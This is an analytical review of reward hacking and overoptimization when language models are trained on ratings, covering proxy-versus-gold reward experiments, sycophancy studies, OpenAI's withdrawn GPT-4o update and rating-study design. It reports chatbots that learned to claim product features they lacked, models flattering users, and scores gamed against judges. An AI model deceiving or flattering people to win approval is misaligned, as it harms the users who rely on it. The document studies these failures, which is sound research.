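Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways true benefit can change as best-of-n and similar methods select harder. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They give a theorem that benefit changes direction at most once if it has a floor and a ceiling. The theorem seems too strong as stated. In the example here, benefit rises, falls and rises again, and it would still do so if every benefit were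 limited to between −5 and 5. The guarantee holds only if the expected benefit at each rating also changes direction at most once as the rating increases. A developer who has found one peak therefore can't be sure that benefit won't rise again beyond it.

A small amount of optimization can make misleading responses common. Raising their share from 0.5% to 50%, with nothing else changed, takes a KL divergence of only 1.96 nats, and best-of-100 can reach 3.62. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had led the system to copy words the judge scored highly, and the system's precision at identifying defects had not changed. The case shows that a way of winning approval without helping anyone can spread quickly when a procedure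 rewards it. It supports only part of the example, because the judge was a model and the responses were useless rather than harmful.

### How much of this applies to real ratings

The theorems describe what happens as the threshold rises indefinitely, and no developer selects that hard. They don't establish where a downturn begins, which could be at the top 10%, as in the evenly spread case above, or at the top one in four million. The worked example also shows that benefit can fall at practical levels of selection even when the limit is favourable. The example is benign by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions, since ordinary responses eventually dominate the extreme top and benefit there grows without limit. Yet the average response in the top 0.3% does harm, and best-of-n reaches that level with a few hundred samples. The theorems show that the shape of the errors matters, and a correlation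 doesn't reveal that shape. To find where the downturn starts, a developer has to measure benefit at the levels of selection it plans to use.

Real ratings also have a maximum. On a scale of one to five stars, nobody can overrate a response by more than four stars, so the errors can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues argue that bounded errors still behave as heavy-tailed in practice if they get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed distribution within their range. That is plausible for a reward model, whose scores usually have no fixed maximum, but less so for star ratings, where the largest possible error isn't much larger than a typical one.

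Misleading responses can make benefit fall even without a heavy tail or an unlimited scale, so this part of the argument still applies when ratings have a ceiling, though in a different form. Suppose people give five stars to the top 10% of responses in the example. Those responses have an average benefit of 1.25, and selecting by stars can't go any further, so benefit never falls. Stars don't separate the 5% of these responses that are misleading from the rest, but a reward model trained on comparisons between pairs of responses might. If people comparing two five-star responses usually prefer the flattering one, the model will learn to rank it higher, and optimizing against that model will reach the part of the table where benefit is negative. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which superficial correlates of quality dominate the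 score once optimization moves outside the data the reward was based on.

Treating optimization as selection above a threshold is also a simplification. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* lists it among its strong assumptions, because training has its own biases and does more than filter what the model already says. Training may spread a misleading habit less than selection would if the habit is hard to learn, or more if it is easy. The tables here are therefore exact for best-of-n but only approximate for reinforcement learning.

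Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are much more pessimistic. They argue that the strong kind of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimization. They consider it a plausible default because error can grow in any of the many directions that a proxy leaves unmeasured, so it is unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal. This is a good reason to suspect heavy tails, but it doesn't establish them. The results they rely on cover only particular families of distribution. Even if errors were heavy-tailed, independent errors would only return benefit to its starting level. For optimization to do harm, the worst responses must be among the most overrated, and that claim about people's judgement needs its own evidence.

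In the worked example, the 0.5% of responses that are misleading lower the overall correlation by 0.05 and the average benefit of the top 0.3% by 2.8 standard deviations. Analyzing the ratings alone would not reveal that fall in benefit. A developer could find it by asking enough people who received top-rated responses how things turned out three weeks later. Maier and colleagues argue that the error's tail is out of reach because nobody can write the true goal as a formula, but such a study doesn't need one. They are right, though, that the breaking point could be anywhere beyond the highest ratings the study covers.

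## What happened when ratings were optimized

To observe benefit falling as ratings rise, researchers have to measure benefit separately while optimizing the ratings. Measuring benefit is slow and expensive, so the most thorough experiments use a second model's score instead. The experiments that measure benefit more directly are smaller, or they compare kinds of response without training a model on people's ratings. Two other cases come from deployed assistants, for which there are many ratings but no measured outcomes.

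### A larger model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Collecting enough human comparisons to trace a smooth curve would have cost too much, so they replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold model, and called its score the gold score. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses, set aside a tenth of the comparisons for checking, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

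The proxy score kept rising as optimization continued. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average gold score to zero, wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data and depend on the proxy's size and the number of comparisons it was trained on. If β were zero, the gold score would rise in proportion to d without limit. The bell-curve model predicts roughly this for best-of-n, and the proxy scores did rise roughly this way. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the difference in slope between the proxy score and the α term to the regressional effect. They attribute β mostly to the extremal effect, because optimization reaches responses unlike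 those the proxy was trained on.

The best-of-n formula puts the peak gold score at d = α/2β. The score returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Overshooting the peak moderately therefore loses little of the gain. If the gold score peaks at best-of-100, or 3.62 nats, best-of-16 already achieves about 91% of the largest possible gain, and best-of-3,800 still keeps 83% of it. Losing the whole gain would take about 14.5 nats, or five million samples for each prompt.

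Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. This margin is wider than for best-of-n, but reinforcement learning uses it up faster. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. The two methods looked much more alike when measured against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

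Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They report that the formula predicted the new results accurately. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker, because they chose it after seeing all the data and then checked whether a fit to the early part of each curve predicted the rest. That formula also can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which are the only scores a developer normally sees.

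The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. A researcher who looked at a handful of prompts could easily see no downturn, or one in the wrong place.

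Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up better under optimization. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Optimization improved a 6-billion-parameter language model less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because the larger model started out better. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

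They also used the formula to estimate how much it would help to collect fresh comparisons and retrain the proxy during reinforcement learning. If the developer does this k times over the same total distance d, the final gold score rises by βd log k. The α term stays the same, so retraining doesn't reduce the regressional shortfall. They calculated this gain rather than measuring it, and assumed that α and β stay constant from one round to the next.

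The experiment shows that gold scores can start to fall under optimization just because the proxy fails to reproduce its labels. It can't show whether the responses with the highest gold scores would have helped anyone.

### Judges that write a verdict

Four years later, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reported a similar experiment with a different kind of proxy. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes which is better, instead of giving each a number. Some of the reward models gave a verdict at once, and others reasoned in writing first. The responses were short stories.

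Raychev and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters as the gold standard, using 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit and counting the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of the pairs held back from training. They used it to label more pairs, and trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. They then used each judge to train a writing model by online direct preference optimization, in which the writing model produces two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the algorithm makes stories like it more probable. Every ten training steps, they compared the current stories with others and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten times out of eleven.

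In one run with a reasoning judge and a writing model of 4 billion parameters each, the judge's rating of the stories rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. These ratings imply that the judge would rate a story from step 460 above one from step 320 about 72% of the time, and the gold model would do so only 15% of the time.

The size of the fall is uncertain because the ratings are noisy. The same run's gold rating was 577 ten steps before the end. In a comparison run with an untrained judge, the gold rating rose from 414 to 542 over those ten steps. The peak is also the highest of 47 noisy measurements, so it is probably too high, for the same reason that the top-rated of 47 responses is probably overrated. Still, the fall of 301 points is more than twice the larger of these ten-step changes. Raychev and colleagues ran each configuration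 once and describe the result as a divergence between the judge and the reference model. They explicitly don't claim that people would have found the later stories worse.

Other runs showed no such downturn. When an 8-billion-parameter judge trained a 4-billion-parameter writing model, the gold rating was highest at step 460, near the end of the records, whether or not the judge reasoned first. Relaxing the penalty for moving away from the starting model also helped. As its coefficient fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, though not every reduction raised it. The gold rating might have peaked and then fallen with further optimization, but these runs show that a developer can optimize quite hard against an imperfect judge while the gold rating is still rising.

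In the same experiment, the reasoning judges at every size agreed with the gold model more often than the direct judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet training with the direct judges produced a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. From peak to final step, the gold rating dropped by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with direct ones. Raychev and colleagues also saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training. Training with the version that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time produced a better writing model than training with a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

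This is direct evidence that agreement over a fixed set of responses can rank two proxies in the wrong order. It isn't strong evidence about reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and three of the eight differences are small enough that resampling the comparisons could produce them.

There are also reasons to doubt the gold ratings. In one configuration, 94% of the stories from a direct judge's best-rated writing model opened with the same line. When a much larger model from the same family compared the best stories from the direct and reasoning judges, it chose the direct judge's story 42 of 80 times, which is no clear preference. Gold ratings that rise along with repetition may be unreliable, so even the runs without a downturn in those ratings don't establish that the stories improved.

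### Customers who find out what they bought

Liang and colleagues replaced the gold model with an outcome that has a definite value. In the simulated shop described in the first section, the customer chooses among three products. Only the chatbot sees the feature list, and some of the entries are blank. The customer's benefit, which they call utility, is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. If the product meets the requirement, utility is the lowest price of any option that does, divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. For example, if a customer needs an 8K television and pays $1,860 when another 8K set costs $1,438, the utility is 0.77.

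The assistants were two open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and said which shop had served it better. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons to train the assistant. Under immediate feedback, the customer compared the shops right after the conversation. Under what they call hindsight simulation, a model first simulated the outcome of the purchase, and the customer compared the shops knowing that outcome.

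The table gives the final scores for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to the same −1 to 1 range as utility. Liang and colleagues used two training methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses reinforcement learning against a reward model.

| Training method | When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
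|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell steadily to below zero. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement, because only that result scores below zero. Most of them gave the chatbot five stars. The models had learned to claim features that the products lacked. PPO raised satisfaction slightly more than DPO did and lowered utility further.

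With feedback after the outcome, satisfaction and utility rose together. Satisfaction ended far lower than under immediate feedback, probably because an honest chatbot sometimes has to tell a customer that no option is suitable. A developer who compared the four models by satisfaction would have ranked the two harmful ones first. The improvement didn't depend much on an accurate simulation. When the 7-billion-parameter assistant simulated the outcomes itself, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the simulator isn't shown the conversation. It may predict badly, but the chatbot can't improve a prediction by making a product sound better than it is.

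The same pattern appeared in the two other settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Training in the shop setting also affected unrelated tasks. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can tell made-up content from real content, accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback but was 58% after training with simulated outcomes.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy a product and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could then keep or return the product.

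| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings but led to different utilities. The average person who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have been better off buying nothing. Liang and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher immediate ratings had higher utility. They did with the chatbot trained on feedback given after the outcome, but with the other chatbot the correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

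This is the clearest case of benefit itself falling when a model optimizes approval, though the conditions made that result more likely. The chatbot knew everything about the products and the customer knew almost nothing, so lies were easy to tell and hard to catch, whereas real shoppers can read the label. The customers whose approval trained the models were simulated, although in ten test scenarios the simulated customer's choice of shop always matched that of the majority of 30 people. People in the final study spent no money of their own and learned the outcome within minutes instead of weeks. The study also had no group using the untrained model, so it shows that one kind of training left people worse off than the other, and only the simulation shows a decline from the starting point.

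### Flattering replies and the wish to make amends

The outcome of personal advice is less definite than the customers' outcome, which was a fact about a product. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on people who talk to an AI about a quarrel. The paper defines a sycophantic reply as one that affirms the user's actions more than the facts warrant. The experiments measured both how people rated such replies and what they intended to do next.

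In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four stories from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all four, but GPT-4o had answered that the writer was not. Each participant imagined being the writer and read either GPT-4o's reply or a version rewritten to agree with the forum. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

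The participants then rated the reply, said how much they thought they had been in the right, and answered three questions about repairing the relationship: whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. All answers were on scales from 1 to 7. The table compares people who saw the flattering replies with people who saw the critical ones.

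| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rating of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Intention to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

Like the rare, misleading replies in the previous section's worked example, these replies earn higher ratings and lower the later measurement, but they aren't rare. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 forum posts where readers had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. The peer-reviewed version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405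 participants, and again finds that a single flattering conversation made people less willing to make amends.

The outcome here is an intention, reported a few minutes after the conversation. In the UK trial, most people reported following the advice, yet their well-being was no higher than the comparison group's. An intention to apologise may be an equally poor guide to whether anyone apologises or whether an apology helps. Less repair also may not have been worse in the second experiment, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody judged who had been in the wrong. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

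The critical chatbot had instructions to find the person's behaviour unacceptable, so the 10% difference is between flattery and condemnation. Neither experiment includes an even-handed reply, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery lowering the wish to repair and how much from criticism raising it. The gap in outcomes between a flattering reply and a balanced one would be smaller, and the gap in ratings might be too.

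Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings. They argue that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering. That fits what they found in the 11 models, but it doesn't follow from their experiments. Their results show that a procedure favouring the higher-rated reply would favour flattery, in a setting where flattery changes what people intend to do.

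### Thumbs-up data in deployed assistants

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how this can happen in a product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on 25 April. Within days it was clear that the model was too agreeable. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April, which took about a day.

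The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains on many reward signals at once, and its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

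Before launch, the model did generally well on offline evaluations, which run it on fixed sets of questions, including those for behaviour. In A/B tests, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

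The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem because it relied on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, the same kinds of approval that the new signal had rewarded. If training had made the model better at pleasing people without helping them, all of these measures would have gone up. The people whose doubts turned out to be right had judged the responses by something other than whether users liked them.

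OpenAI published no figures and didn't test the changes one at a time afterward, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. It also didn't measure whether users of the withdrawn version were harmed. The company did say that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse in some cases. Here, a large developer optimized partly for immediate approval, its approval-based checks looked good, and its own staff then judged the result bad enough to withdraw.

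*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for harmful patterns. An automated system flagged conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values. In one pattern, the assistant wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and people appeared to use them word for word. The most common kind of severe case, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

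In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those flagged as moderate or severe received thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. It didn't reliably discourage responses with disempowerment potential, and sometimes gave the response with more of it the higher score. So both the ratings and a model trained partly to correct for their faults can favour worse responses in a rare kind of conversation.

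A flagged conversation is one that might disempower someone, but the flag doesn't measure whether the person benefited. Sharma and colleagues could rarely see what people did afterwards, though they found a few cases in which users sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it. People who press a feedback button are not typical users. Sharma and colleagues also note that someone may approve of a conversation because they really do want another party to decide for them. The share of flagged conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, and a change in who gives feedback could explain it.

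### Where benefit fell and where only a score did

The table covers the cases in which someone optimized a model, and lists what they used to check the result.

| Case | What was optimized | Independent check | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Score of a proxy reward model | Score of a larger reward model | Rose, then fell |
| Raychev and colleagues, 4B reasoning judge | Verdicts of the judge | Ratings by a 32B model | Rose, then fell |
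| Raychev and colleagues, 8B judges | Verdicts of the judge | Ratings by a 32B model | Still at its highest near the end |
| Liang and colleagues, immediate feedback | Simulated customers' approval | Whether the purchase met the requirement, and its price | Fell below zero |
| Liang and colleagues, feedback after the outcome | Simulated customers' approval once they knew the outcome | The same | Rose throughout |
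| OpenAI | Several signals, including thumbs-up data | Expert testers' impressions | Slightly off, and later withdrawn |

Only the simulated shop showed a fall in benefit itself, and there a formula defined benefit and the setting made deception easy. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues, the score that fell came from a larger model and may not track what people would gain. The sycophancy experiments and the Claude conversations involved no optimization, but in them people rated some kinds of response highly that probably served them worse. Such responses make otherwise harmless rating errors harmful.

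In every experiment that used a gold score, optimizing against an imperfect proxy raised that score over a long stretch, and in several the score was still rising when the records ended. A downturn is therefore possible but not inevitable, and where it occurred varied with the size of the proxy, the amount of data behind it and the kind of feedback. None of these cases combined ratings from real people, optimization against those ratings and outcomes measured weeks later. A developer who wants to know where benefit peaks for its own assistant has to collect that evidence itself, starting by deciding which responses to collect it on.

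## Which responses a study has to cover

A study of ratings and outcomes has to cover the part of the rating scale that the developer's planned training will favour. It also has to compare different answers to the same question, because training changes the answers but not what people ask.

### From planned training to a top fraction

About 63% of the time, the response that best-of-n chooses is in the top 1/n, by rating, of the responses the model would give to that prompt. About 95% of the time, it is in the top 3/n. A developer planning best-of-100 therefore needs outcomes for responses in the top 3% for each prompt, including many from the top 1%.

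| n | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Top 1/n | Top 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 6% | 19% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The KL column is log n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping only the top share q of responses gives a KL of log(1/q) nats, so for large n, best-of-n moves the model about as far as keeping the top 2.7/n would. Responses have to be ranked by the same scores that training uses. If those scores come from a reward model, the study has to cover the top 3% by its scores, even if people would have ranked other responses highest.

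For reinforcement learning, KL divergence gives only an upper limit on how much the average score can rise. If scores follow a bell curve, a divergence of K nats can raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 1.9 at 1.8 nats and 4.5 at 10 nats. Best-of-n comes close to this limit, but reinforcement learning can fall far short of it, partly because the model also changes in ways unrelated to the score. For example, if a model starts opening every answer with a phrase it used to open with once in a thousand answers, that alone adds 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000 does. Gao and colleagues also point to how the two methods search, since best-of-n stays close to the starting model while each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended.

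The score is a better guide than the divergence to which responses a study has to cover. A developer can run a short pilot of the planned training, score the pilot model's responses, and see where they fall among the starting model's scores for the same prompts. If they average 2.5 standard deviations above the starting model's mean, the pilot has raised scores about as much as best-of-100 would, and the study again has to cover the top 3% of the starting model's responses. But reinforcement learning can reach a similar score with responses that the starting model would almost never give, so the study also needs some of the pilot model's own responses.

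A developer who trains very lightly may not need any of this. Wahi gives a limit for any method. If all rating errors lie within a range of width M, the average error can grow by at most M × √(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the limit is a tenth of the range. At 2 nats it is the whole range and therefore uninformative, and best-of-16 already reaches 1.8 nats.

### Answers to the same prompt

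Some questions are easier to answer well than others, so a correlation pooled across all prompts can be high even when ratings barely distinguish two answers to the same question.

Suppose 80% of the variance in both ratings and benefit lies between prompts, where the two correlate at 0.95, and the other 20% lies between answers to the same prompt, where they correlate at 0.1. The pooled correlation is

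0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78.

A developer who saw the pooled correlation of 0.78 and assumed normal distributions would expect best-of-100 to raise benefit by about 1.96 standard deviations. The actual gain would be 0.11, because benefit varies less than half as much among answers to one prompt as among responses overall, and ratings are only weakly related to benefit among those answers. If the correlation within prompts were −0.1, the pooled correlation would still be 0.74, but best-of-100 would leave people slightly worse off than no optimization.

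Pooling can also hide a good signal. If people with the worst problems rate warmly and benefit little, the correlation between prompts might be zero. With a correlation of 0.8 within prompts and the same split of variance, the pooled correlation would be 0.16, even though training on those ratings would work well.

A study has to take the top fraction within each prompt for the same reason. With 80% of the variance in ratings between prompts, a prompt whose answers get average ratings would have only about one in ten million of its responses in the top 1% of the whole pool. That top 1% would consist almost entirely of answers to easy questions, whereas best-of-100 picks a top-rated answer to every question, including the hard ones.

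To get the correlation that training exploits, the developer subtracts each prompt's average rating and average benefit before correlating. With two responses per prompt, it can correlate the difference in rating with the difference in benefit. Subtracting the averages matters even more for reward-model scores than for ratings. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the comparisons the reward model learned from, so the gap between its scores for two prompts may mean nothing. The study also has to give different answers to different people who asked much the same thing, because one person can't follow two pieces of conflicting advice and report on both.

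### Errors among the highest-rated responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask which of a proxy's errors matter most when a developer trains against it with a KL penalty. They assume that a response's proxy score depends only on its gold score. Their main theorem also assumes that the gold scores of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which amounts to measuring quality by percentile, and that the proxy scores are spread the same way. The proxy can therefore misrank responses but can't bunch their scores together.

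Under these assumptions, the KL divergence after training depends only on the penalty coefficient β and not on which responses the proxy gets wrong. The average gold score after training is

∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where g(u) is the true percentile of the response that the proxy places at percentile u. This is a weighted average in which the weight grows exponentially with the proxy's ranking. For small β, the top share β of responses receives about 63% of the weight, as the top 1/n does in best-of-n. With β = 0.01, training costs 3.6 nats and concentrates on the top 1%, just as best-of-100 does.

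The next table shows the formula's results for four proxies. Each entry is the chance that a response from the trained model is truly better than one from the starting model, so 50% means training did not improve the responses.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Perfect proxy | Top 10% in reverse order | Bottom 90% in reverse order | Worst 0.5% ranked above everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 74% | 74% | 46% | 72% |
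| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 89% | 64% | 86% |
| 0.03 | 2.51 | 97% | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 99% | 91% | 99% | 60% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide training. The column with the bottom 90% reversed supports the second conclusion at 2.5 nats and above, where a proxy that ranks only the top tenth correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one. They calculate that ranking the top 40% correctly is close to ideal at every level of pressure. But at 0.36 nats, training on the proxy that ranks only the top tenth correctly leaves the model worse than it started, because light training still depends on how ordinary responses are ranked. A developer who plans light training should therefore spread the study across the whole range of ratings.

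Their first conclusion, that the win rate collapses when the proxy is wrong about the best responses, needs a qualification. If the proxy only shuffles the top 10%, the win rate can't end below 90%. To bring it back to 50%, the proxy would have to reverse the whole top half. The win rate does collapse in the last column, but that is because the proxy ranks some of the worst responses highest. So "high-reward" has to mean highly rated, whether or not the response is beneficial. A study that only checked whether ratings correctly order responses known to be good would miss the flattering, harmful reply.

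The assumptions leave out two things that matter for advice. The proxy's score depends only on the gold score, so two equally good answers always get the same rating, which rules out ordinary noise and therefore the regressional effect. Percentiles also don't show how bad a response is, since the worst 0.5% might be slightly unhelpful or might lead people to lose their jobs.

### An experiment on the top of the scale

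Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, a smaller model checked responses against it, and reinforcement learning trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting scores. To refine a rubric, they showed GPT-4.1 two responses and had it add criteria that distinguished them. The two responses came from either a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or a better one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). They then measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's responses to those of a stronger version of Qwen.

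| Rubric | Agreement with GPT-4.1, better responses | Agreement with GPT-4.1, weaker responses | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one pair of good responses | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one pair of better responses | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four pairs of better responses | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
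| The same, from a more varied set of models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The clearest comparison is between the second and third rows. Using better responses raised agreement by 3.6 points among the stronger responses and lowered it by 1.2 among the weaker ones, and the trained model won more often in both fields. In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained on the most refined rubrics sustained their performance for much longer.

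The last row has lower agreement at the top than the row above it but higher win rates, so agreement at the top can't fully explain the win rates. Agreement also stayed below 50% throughout, partly because a tie between two responses counted as a miss. The study used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results so that differences in taste wouldn't affect the comparison. The win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics captured one model's preferences.

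A developer with too few highly rated responses might add some from a stronger model. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on 5,000 such responses plus 5,000 of the model's own, and the reward model guided training no better than it had without the additions. They note that other teams have succeeded with up to 20 million such responses. Using them in a study of outcomes raises a more basic problem, because a stronger model's best advice may help people for reasons that don't apply to the weaker model's best-rated advice.

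### Errors that do no harm

Some errors at the top of the scale are not worth finding. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient training, the kind of reinforcement learning that developers commonly use on language models. This training makes a response more likely when its score is above the model's current average and less likely when it is below. An error that leaves a response's score below that average therefore rarely matters, unless the response is actually one of the best.

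Some errors in a proxy even help training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response has a gold score of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. The model starts out giving the mediocre response half the time and the best one 5 to 15% of the time. When trained on the true scores, it stalls on the mediocre response. When trained on a proxy that scores the mediocre response at −1, it moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long when the best response is rare enough.

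Something similar happened in a real model trained to follow two formatting instructions at once. When the model was already much better at one instruction, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only that one. Giving credit only for following both could teach it both, though this worked in only about half of the runs in the paper's main example.

For a study of benefit, this makes overrating a more urgent problem than underrating. Training makes overrated bad answers more common, whereas an underrated good answer is a missed opportunity. Mediocre answers that everyone likes can also hold training back, even if they harm nobody.

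Shang and colleagues then tested whether ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a reward model picks the better response, predicts how well training goes. They trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and took the gold scores from another reward model. They also tried a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response still scores below the model's average. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of accuracy and the gain in gold score, calculated from the results they list. The last column shows the results for one of the 13, an InternLM2 reward model that ranked 82.8% of the comparisons correctly.

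| Starting model | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Change in gold score with the InternLM2 reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | +0.22 (lowest of 13) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | −1.95 (lowest of 13) |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | +0.28 (highest of 13) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.97 (lowest of 13) |

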